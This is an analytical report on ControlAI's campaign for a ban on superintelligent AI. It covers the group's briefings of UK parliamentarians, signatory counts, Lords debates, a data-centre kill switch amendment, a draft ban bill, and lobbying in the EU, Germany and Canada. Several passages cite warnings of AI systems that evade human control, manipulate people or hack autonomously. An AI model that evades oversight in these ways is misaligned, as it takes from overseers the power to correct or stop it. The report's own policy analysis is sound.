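# ControlAI's influence and track record on AI policy

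## Signing up UK parliamentarians

ControlAI is a London-based nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti founded it in 2023 and is its chief executive. It operates in Britain as a private company limited by guarantee and in the United States as a 501(c)(4), according to its *About Us* page. American law lets a 501(c)(4) lobby without limit and keep its donors' names private. In the group's impact report, posted on the forum LessWrong, Miotti put the staff at fewer than 15 people and described the budget as small for the scale of the problem (Andrea, 2026).

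Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. ControlAI instead defines it on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. ControlAI argues that such a system could arrive before 2030, that nobody has a method for containing or controlling it, and that it could therefore cause human extinction. The danger would be the same wherever a company built it, so a country gains little if it alone decides not to build it. The group therefore wants national bans and an international agreement similar to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, enforced through inspections and sanctions.

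ControlAI's strategy is called the Direct Institutional Plan. The group drafts policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then tries to brief everyone with a role in democratic decisions, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position. Miotti argues that most decision-makers have never heard the case against superintelligence, and that no government will make the sacrifices needed to stop the technology until they have. ControlAI tested the plan first in the UK. It says it began systematically briefing British lawmakers in November 2024, and it started without any parliamentary contacts.

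### From cold email to signature

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, gives the fullest account of the method. She began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but found this slow and had more success than she expected contacting members cold. When they did not answer, she kept writing, because she thought a reply depended mostly on her message being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

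García Martínez offered parliamentarians a 45-minute briefing, usually with two ControlAI staff in the room. This was valuable because hardly any parliamentary office has someone who can read up on AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and some peers have none. She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as help with a speech.

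García Martínez opened the briefing by handing the member the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and letting them read the names. She reasoned that if she raised the risk of extinction herself, the listener would ask "How so?" and she would carry the whole burden of proof. She then explained that developers train these systems on data instead of programming them line by line, understand little of what goes on inside them, and are making them more autonomous. Builders of bridges, medicines and aircraft must demonstrate safety before the public uses their products, and she asked why AI should be different. When some members objected that chief executives talk up the danger to attract investment, she pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to company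 employees who were willing to forfeit equity to do the same.

ControlAI then asked the parliamentarians to sign. In a May 2026 assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author, both members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, describe the process as a five-step funnel: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. They credit the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk, or roughly one for every six signatures. Later, in an unusually forceful article for the defence think tank RUSI, Browne (2026), a signatory and former defence secretary, argued that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition on superintelligence.

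### What the signatories agreed to

Browne's position goes well beyond what he signed. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is three short paragraphs long and does not call for a ban. It opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, so signatories agree only that these people said so. The second paragraph praises specialised AI for benefiting growth and public services, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last calls on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

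People with quite different aims can sign that. Baroness Berger, a signatory who has become a leading voice for the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, guardrails, and formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat. The number of signatories therefore measures concern about superintelligence and support for regulation, but it is a poor measure of support for ControlAI's central demand. In September 2026, ControlAI published a stronger request, a letter calling for an outright ban, which more than 70 MPs and peers signed, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

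### The count

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three, or about two dozen, had signed. In early November ControlAI (2025) announced 85 signatories, and on 11 November it named Lord Goldsmith as the 90th. The total passed 100 in the second week of December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. On 5 May 2026 it stood at 125, with 93 signatories from Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The latest figure, on ControlAI's home page in August 2026, was "over 125".

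ControlAI signed up about eleven parliamentarians a month between May and November 2025 and about six a month over the following half-year. After that, the published totals hardly changed. The most willing members may have already signed, or the staff may have turned to other work.

All these totals come from ControlAI, but it publishes the names, so outsiders can check them. Its list in May 2026 had 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures, five short of the 125. The support is cross-party, as ControlAI says, but it is thinnest in the parties with the most MPs. Of the MPs elected in 2024, all four from Plaid Cymru, all four Greens and five of the nine from the SNP had signed, compared with 25 of the 411 from Labour, 3 of the 121 Conservatives and 1 of the 72 Liberal Democrats.

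The 32 devolved members have no vote on a Westminster bill. Of these, 25 sat in the Scottish Parliament or the Welsh Senedd, which both had elections on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's count.

### How many signatures came from briefings

ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026, and lgonza reports that 48.5% of the politicians it met went on to sign. The rate excludes politicians who supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed by email or on arrival.

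If each of 160 meetings was with a different, unpersuaded politician, 48.5% would be about 78 signatures, and about 47 of the 125 would have come by another route. The gap may well be larger, because at least one of the briefings was for the Prime Minister's office, which could not sign. lgonza estimates that constituents' emails explain only five to ten of the remaining signatures. The other signatories presumably signed by email without a briefing, or had decided to sign before their briefing.

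The sign-up rate also rose. If about 24 of the first 70 politicians signed (34%), roughly 54 of the next 90 (60%) must have signed to bring the total to 78. García Martínez describes keeping about 80% of her pitch fixed and experimenting with the rest, so the briefings may have improved. A longer list of respectable names would also have made signing easier. Some politicians may have met ControlAI early and signed months later, in which case delayed signatures explain part of the apparent increase.

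### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza's assessment attempts to gauge whether 125 signatures in sixteen months is a lot by comparing the campaign with others. Its two authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found and still belong to. ControlAI supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft, and the post ends by recommending more funding for ControlAI. The authors declare the conflict of interest at the top and invite criticism.

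They chose eight well-known and fairly successful British campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting, and compared them on recruitment, staffing and the advantages each had at launch. The table shows ControlAI and six of these campaigns. It leaves out the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, which was signing up local councillors rather than parliamentarians, and Greenpeace, which was signing up voters. The totals and staff numbers are lgonza's, and the last column divides one by the other.

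| Campaign | Who signed up, and to what | Total | Period | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | MPs, peers and devolved members, to a statement | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | MPs, to a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | MPs, to an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
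| Zero Hour (2020) | MPs and peers, to a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Conservative MPs, to open letters | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Conservative MPs, to broad principles | 130 at peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (1986) | Parliamentarians, to cross-party groups | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

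lgonza concludes from figures like these that ControlAI was among the fastest recruiters in the set, and that its briefings yielded more signatures per member of staff than any other method. The claim about speed holds for the raw totals, though counting from November 2024, as ControlAI does, would lower its rate to between 83 and 88 a year. The claim about staff is weaker. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, and if it had only one, its yield per person was well above ControlAI's. If only the roughly 78 signatures that followed a briefing are counted, ControlAI's yield drops to about 20 per person per year, below the bottom of Zero Hour's range.

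Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI, as a small organisation that asks parliamentarians to back a specific position in public. ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures and Zero Hour's does not. At Westminster alone, ControlAI gained about 70 names a year and Zero Hour 45. Both signed up about 35 MPs a year, ControlAI with roughly 46 in sixteen months and Zero Hour with 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in one year. ControlAI's advantage over Zero Hour lies entirely in the House of Lords, where it recruited about 35 peers a year to Zero Hour's 10. Peers are useful allies and can start debates, but they don't face election and the Commons can usually overrule them.

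Any campaign is likely to sign up the most sympathetic members early, so comparing sixteen months of ControlAI's campaign with more than five years of Zero Hour's probably favours ControlAI.

### What a signature is worth

A sceptic can reasonably say that signing is easy for a backbencher. Signatories aren't bound to vote for anything, and they ask the government to keep a promise that Labour made in 2024, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. lgonza seems generous in rating the request as "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour's request to support a particular bill.

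The best reply is that the subject was new. Before the campaign began, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a public statement on extinction from AI. People told García Martínez at the outset that no lawmaker would ever support such strong wording. Politicians who signed risked looking foolish, and the risk was highest for those who signed first. By contrast, when Zero Hour started, Parliament had already adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency.

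lgonza also stresses how little ControlAI had to work with: no insiders among its founders, no celebrity backers at launch, no established organisation behind it and no existing public sentiment to draw on. Most of this seems fair, but the point about public sentiment does not. The assessment counts a poll showing 61% support for a referendum as an advantage for the People's Pledge. ControlAI's own polling with YouGov, which García Martínez was already showing to parliamentarians in the campaign's first months, found 79% in favour of a UK AI regulator and 87% in favour of making developers prove their systems safe before release. What ControlAI lacked was a public that already cared enough about the issue to press MPs on it.

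lgonza concedes that nobody knows how many of the signatories would have spoken up anyway. Some already knew the subject, including Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017–18, and Viscount Camrose, who had been the minister for AI. But most of the people García Martínez met knew little about it, and lgonza found no comparable group of legislators in the other countries they searched, even though those countries also had press coverage of AI risk. ControlAI probably caused most of these signatures, even if the wider news made its job easier.

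The comparison is with successful campaigns, so it cannot show how often signatures lead to laws. The Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum, but both had far more support outside Parliament than ControlAI did. ControlAI had also concentrated on people who do not run the government. From the official disclosures for late 2024 to late 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

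## Attempts to change British law

From January 2026, ControlAI's allies in Parliament went beyond signing its statement and began using procedures open to members outside the government. A peer can secure a short debate that a minister has to answer, and an MP can propose an amendment to a government bill or introduce a bill of their own. These procedures make ministers state a position, but they seldom produce a law, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable and Labour's majority lets it win nearly every vote there.

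### Two debates in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, secured the first debate, on 8 January 2026, after the head of MI5 warned of AI systems that might evade human control. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes Hansard. He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it, all of which ControlAI was also requesting. Baroness Ritchie, from the Labour benches, credited briefings by ControlAI's advisers for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight.

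Most of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister wanted more regulation or oversight, but not all for Fairfax's reasons. Baroness Kidron was also worried about Britain's dependence on American suppliers. Baroness Harding wanted something like the Warnock inquiry of the 1980s, which set limits on embryo research before scientists could reach them.

Lord Leong replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, under existing laws such as those on data protection and equality. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general-purpose AI a free pass. Leong said the government was still working out at what level to regulate, and that he personally thought it would be very difficult for one AI bill to cover everything. Labour had promised something much narrower in its 2024 manifesto: "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful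 AI models".

On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He and Baroness Foster both thanked ControlAI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Foster saw the second such debate within a month as a sign of growing concern, but ControlAI had helped with both debates, so they reflected its work at least as much.

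Ten members spoke before the minister and split about evenly. Hunt argued that countries had agreed nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in times at least as turbulent. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable models. Baroness Neville-Jones considered a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president.

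Lord Markham made the most detailed opposing case. He said that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium and large plants that other countries can observe, yet North Korea still acquired the weapons. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide, so a unilateral halt would leave it to worse actors. ControlAI also wants an international ban, so the disagreement is about whether inspectors could enforce one. Lord Goldsmith had partly answered this in the first debate, saying that the most advanced AI depends on chips that few machines can make and that are housed in massive data centres.

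Baroness Lloyd, for the government, restated the point-of-use policy, praised AISI for testing more than 30 models and declined to speculate about legislation. She argued that being competitive in AI would "keep us safest of all". Neither debate ended in a vote, because the procedure does not include one.

### The kill switch amendment

On 18 March Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, tabled New Clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattack. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the clause as joint work between the group and Sobel. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

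NC12 would let ministers make regulations giving themselves a last-resort power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. Its text, in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), sets three conditions for an emergency: an important network or information system has been compromised, an AI system caused or contributed to this, and the result poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

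Sobel told MPs on 2 June that the power would cover the development of superintelligence in British data centres, and that ministers could use it if they had sufficient evidence that things were about to go wrong (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). The text looks narrower, because it requires that a compromise has already happened and that the AI system responsible is available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. A company training an unreleased superintelligence would seem to fall outside it until something went wrong. By then, on ControlAI's own account of the danger, a shutdown order might not work.

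ControlAI also wrote that NC12 "defines superintelligence" and that this could be the first legal definition anywhere. The wording ControlAI quotes as the definition comes from a list of subjects that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months, and no power in the clause depends on that wording.

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June with more than a dozen other new clauses, as the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows. The House voted on only three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). One, a proposal for a digital sovereignty strategy with cross-party support, lost by 255 votes to 77. NC12 did not enter the bill.

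In the Lords, Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power, which he called a "vital safety net", as quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. ControlAI backed that attempt too, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. This time ControlAI wrote the bill itself, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* report.

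ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same wording from Sobel's bill.

Anyone who developed such a system, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, could go to prison for life. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would have to confiscate the model and normally destroy it. A developer who acted intentionally could not use good intentions or a voluntary safety code as a defence.

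Waiting until a system could defeat the army would defeat the purpose, so the draft also covers what it calls precursors:

- **Skills:** hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, where the AI can do these without meaningful human direction. Work designed to produce a material improvement in any of them would count as facilitating superintelligence.
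- **Automated AI research:** AI systems that do AI research and development with substantial autonomy. Pursuing this intentionally would carry the same penalties as building superintelligence.
- **Computing power:** designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers and report how much capacity the largest ones used.

Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models without the company watching. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban and convene a ministerial meeting with other countries at least twice a year.

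These provisions would apply to much of what AI companies already do. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools needed only five hours to beat AISI's toughest test of hacking ability. Under the draft, if a company's work had materially improved an AI system's ability to hack on its own, a court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had acted unreasonably, but the effect would be close to a ban on developing more capable general-purpose models in Britain.

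The draft covers only work that people carry out or direct in the UK. That would include much of what Google DeepMind does from London, but not models that American companies build in the US. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the treaty. Hunt had argued in January that Britain could lead by example, as it did on embryo research.

Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government had refused to support the bill but had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks.

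The Commons scheduled the second reading, where MPs debate a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays, Ten Minute Rule bills usually wait behind other backbench bills, and one MP's objection can block a bill the House has not had time to debate. Sobel's bill was probably not debated. Six days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a different event as the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber.

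Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, had signed ControlAI's statement and co-sponsored NC12. In *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, Mansfield (2026) expected Lake's debate on the evening of 26 October, so the Commons presumably postponed it to 19 November. Lake planned to ask for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", binding rules for the most powerful systems and an international effort led by Britain. The request for binding rules closely follows ControlAI's statement. Backbench debates like this do not oblige the government to act.

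### From asking for regulation to asking for a ban

On 11 September, three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

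In May, ControlAI had 93 signatories at Westminster, all of whom had asked for regulation. At most roughly three-quarters of them, including Goldsmith, went on to sign the letter asking for a ban. The proportion is lower if anyone outside that group also signed the letter.

Even half that proportion would be respectable. A member who had signed the statement as a call for ordinary regulation had an easy reason to go no further. Some may have believed from the start that they were supporting a ban. In the second Lords debate, Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, and he listed a ban first among its proposals. But only about one in twenty members of the two Houses supported the letter, and serving ministers could not sign it because they have to support government policy.

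The request about the G20 got further than the request for a ban. Within weeks, Burnham told the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" during the G20 presidency and develop a new global code, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). The letter may have contributed to this, as may the alarming AI incidents of that summer. The code is meant to capture AI's benefits as well as address its risks, which falls far short of a treaty banning superintelligence.

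### The frontier AI bill

Most of ControlAI's signatories had asked for Labour's own bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In the first Lords debate, Lord Colgrain complained that ministers had been due to introduce it in that session of Parliament, which was nearly over. Three weeks later, Clement-Jones said there had been no consultation or draft. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed instead to a "regulation for growth Bill".

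Starmer's government had planned to require testing before companies released their models, but the Guardian reported on 18 September that the plan had lapsed. Burnham abolished the separate technology department but gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, treated the promotion as an opportunity for the campaign.

People with other concerns were also pressing for a law. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights demanded a comprehensive AI bill, arguing that existing laws could not manage AI's risks, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

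Narayan told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan had overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

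The point about infrastructure may not hold for long either. Leong had told the Lords in January that the government's AI growth zones would make gigawatts of capacity available by 2030.

On 12 October Narayan was less dismissive, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). But he said that the government would not rely on law alone and that no country could meet the challenge by itself. In the Lords in February, a minister had used nearly the same phrase about legislation (Westminster Brief, 2026).

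### The government's October clause

Later that month the government added its own clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary for the website UnHerd, that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. An AI developer could come within the bill indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objected that the government had proposed the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Monday 26 October as probably the only real chance for either House to examine it.

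The government's clause does not appear to derive from NC12, although both belong to the same bill and give ministers powers over AI. NC12 would let ministers switch systems off in an emergency, whereas the government's clause is about inspecting and testing them. It is closer to the compulsory testing that Starmer's government had considered. Tarassenko had also raised the idea of legally compelling companies to open their models to AISI, when he asked in January for a consultation on the pros and cons. Sobel and ControlAI may have helped to convince ministers that the cyber bill should deal with AI, but the summer's incidents gave ministers a reason to act anyway.

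### Why ministers would not go further

At the end of November Burnham told MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point". The head of MI6 called for testing before release to become the norm. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a new law on frontier AI. He said that testing before release should not be a legal duty and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin reports that Reynolds worried mainly that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

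This is a serious worry for a country that relies on American companies for its best AI. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith uses these numbers to warn against regulation, but the EU has a far more extensive AI law and still seems to get most models on time. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU figure gives him some support, although companies have more reason to put up with rules in a much larger market.

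Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing any law. During the June debate on the cyber bill, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah pointed out that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

Another explanation, from critics of the government, is that ministers mostly hear from the industry. lgonza's count of ministerial meetings, at least 530 to about one in the industry's favour, shows a huge gap in access but is weaker evidence of influence. It compares a whole industry with one small campaign group, and many of the meetings were probably about investment, public services or data centres. Ministers who already wanted AI companies to invest in Britain would have met them often anyway.

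The government's reasons for the delay also changed during the year. In January it said that one bill could not cover everything, by early October that copyright law had made a bill unnecessary, and in December that a law would make Britain lose access to the best models. A general reluctance to put off American AI companies would explain all three reasons, and would explain the delay better than any one of them.

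## Campaigns in the European Union, Canada and the United States

A year before ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians, it campaigned over the EU's AI Act. By November 2023 negotiators had nearly finished the Act but were stuck on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The European Parliament wanted to impose obligations on the developers of these models. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that proposed a code of conduct instead, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) documented that two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied their governments heavily for lighter rules.

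ControlAI wanted the EU AI Act to cover foundation models. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that an exemption would have left the most dangerous AI unregulated and made small businesses liable for harm that originated in someone else's model.

The best-documented part of the campaign is a YouGov poll of nearly 4,400 adults in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, conducted between 21 and 28 November. In every country, more than 80% thought the Act should hold developers at least partly responsible for harm from their models, according to ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023). More than two-thirds wanted to require developers to prove that foundation models were safe. At most 6% in any country would have held only distributors responsible.

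The poll appeared in the press a week before the negotiators' next meeting. Davies (2023) covered it for Euronews in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, but gave more space to an open letter to the leaders of the three countries from Atomium, a science and democracy organisation.

### What the Act required

ControlAI says it "defeated" the exemption. The final Act covers these models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

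Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless concluded that France, Germany and Italy had largely succeeded. Negotiators deleted most of the binding obligations that the Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and kept the heavier duties only for models above a threshold of computing power, which only GPT-4 met in early 2024. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable". Both assessments have merit, because ControlAI was comparing the Act with a complete exemption and Corporate Europe Observatory was comparing it with the Parliament's text. The threshold also matters more now, since many models exceed it.

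The evidence that ControlAI affected the outcome is thin. ControlAI's summary of the campaign names no official or negotiator who changed position, and the poll came out only days before the deal. The Parliament had backed binding rules since June. Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) and the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* both opposed the exemption. The Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* records that researchers and think tanks signed a letter supporting a compromise proposed by Spain, which was chairing the member states' talks. The Parliament would probably have insisted on some rules without ControlAI's help.

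Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding access to models, ordering developers to reduce risks, and fining them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). British ministers were still debating such powers in the autumn. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control, according to a Commission notice republished in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the Act does not prohibit superintelligence, and there is no sign that any EU institution has taken up a ban.

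### Germany

ControlAI's more recent work in the EU has centred on Germany, where it had one staff member in early 2026. Andrea reported in March that ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany, up from about 50 two months earlier. This seems to be a combined figure, and most of the lawmakers were probably Canadian, because ControlAI's count for Canada alone passed 120 soon afterwards.

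The briefings had produced little public support. In April the German version of ControlAI's campaign statement had one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag. The page was evidently unfinished, as it called on Canada rather than Germany to negotiate an international ban and invited members of the House of Lords to sign. In August ControlAI's home page gave totals for British and Canadian supporters but none for Germany.

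### Canada

Canada is a better test of whether the British method works elsewhere. Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher, runs the campaign there. He previously worked at the Mila institute in Quebec with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, posted as Ishual (2026), that he has personally briefed more than 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, for at least half an hour each since July 2025. He counts more than 200 briefings in all, so he met many of them more than once.

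Lobbying records are consistent with the scale he describes. *Samuel Buteau*, a page on the lobbying tracker Lobbied, showed 114 communications in the year to late July 2026, some with two or three politicians at a time. Lobbyists generally file such records themselves, so they aren't independent proof.

In June 2026 ControlAI launched a Canadian campaign statement with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators. By late November Buteau put the number at more than 40. The statement says that protecting Canadians from superintelligence "must be a national security priority" and that Canada should negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development.

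AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* names three Liberal MPs, four Conservatives, an independent and seven senators as supporters. The Liberals include two former environment ministers, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. Buteau's lobbying record shows contact with Guilbeault at the end of May, shortly before the launch.

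The sixteenth name is Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois. The Bloc won 22 seats at the 2025 election, and ControlAI's total of more than 30 seems to include every Bloc MP. If so, more than half of the support at the launch came from one party's decision. Winning over a whole parliamentary party is an achievement, but it doesn't show that each of about 20 MPs heard the argument and found it convincing.

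### Comparison with Britain

Buteau's 40 supporters equal about 30% of the 135 lawmakers he briefed, compared with 48.5% in Britain. The real gap may be wider, because the Canadian figure, unlike the British one, probably includes some people who needed no persuading. If the Bloc's endorsement counts as one supporter, Buteau gained roughly one supporter for every seven lawmakers he briefed.

In Canada's favour, the statement had been public for only five months, so some of the lawmakers he had briefed may yet sign. In Britain, about one in three had signed at a similar stage, after the first 70 briefings. The Canadian request was also stronger, and its closest British equivalent is the September letter to the prime minister.

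| | British statement, May 2026 | British letter, September 2026 | Canadian statement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Binding regulation | A national ban and an international agreement | An international prohibition |
| Supporters in the national parliament | 93 | More than 70 | More than 40 |
| Share of all members | About 6% | About 5% | About 9% |

A larger share of parliament has backed a request for prohibition in Canada than in Britain, but not if the Bloc is counted as one supporter. The British letter was also harder to sign in one respect, because it backed a specific domestic bill with criminal penalties, whereas a Canadian MP can support a treaty that would mainly constrain companies in the United States and China.

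Canada was probably a favourable place to repeat the British campaign. Its parliament works much like Britain's, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists warning about AI, live there. Hinton endorsed the statement. The results suggest that one capable advocate can reproduce much of the British campaign in a similar system, but they are weaker evidence that this would work in countries such as Germany.

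### The Canadian hearings

On 1 December 2025 Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, told the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee that Canada should recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and start negotiating an international ban, according to Government of Canada Publications. He also asked that Canada prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, according to the web transcript from the House of Commons of Canada. Lord Fairfax put nearly the same three requests to British ministers five weeks later.

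Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI, testified alongside Leahy. Miotti appeared by video on 26 January 2026 on a panel with the AI researcher Steven Adler and a representative of the Human Line project, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Leahy then spoke to the Senate of Canada's transport and communications committee on 15 April. ControlAI says it has appeared before four committees, two in each house.

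Andrea goes further and says that ControlAI's work "led to a series of hearings" on AI risk. This is possible but hard to confirm. The ethics committee adopted the motion for its study on 17 September 2025, about two months after Buteau's first meeting, and the study covered the challenges and regulation of AI in general. According to openparliament.ca, its other witnesses included the privacy commissioner and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another group worried about extinction. ControlAI more plausibly helped get superintelligence onto the agenda of a study that would have happened anyway.

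No committee appears to have recommended a prohibition yet. The Commons industry committee, which also heard from ControlAI, held its last meeting on AI on 16 June. Giuliani (2026), writing for Mines Action Canada, expected the committee's report in the autumn.

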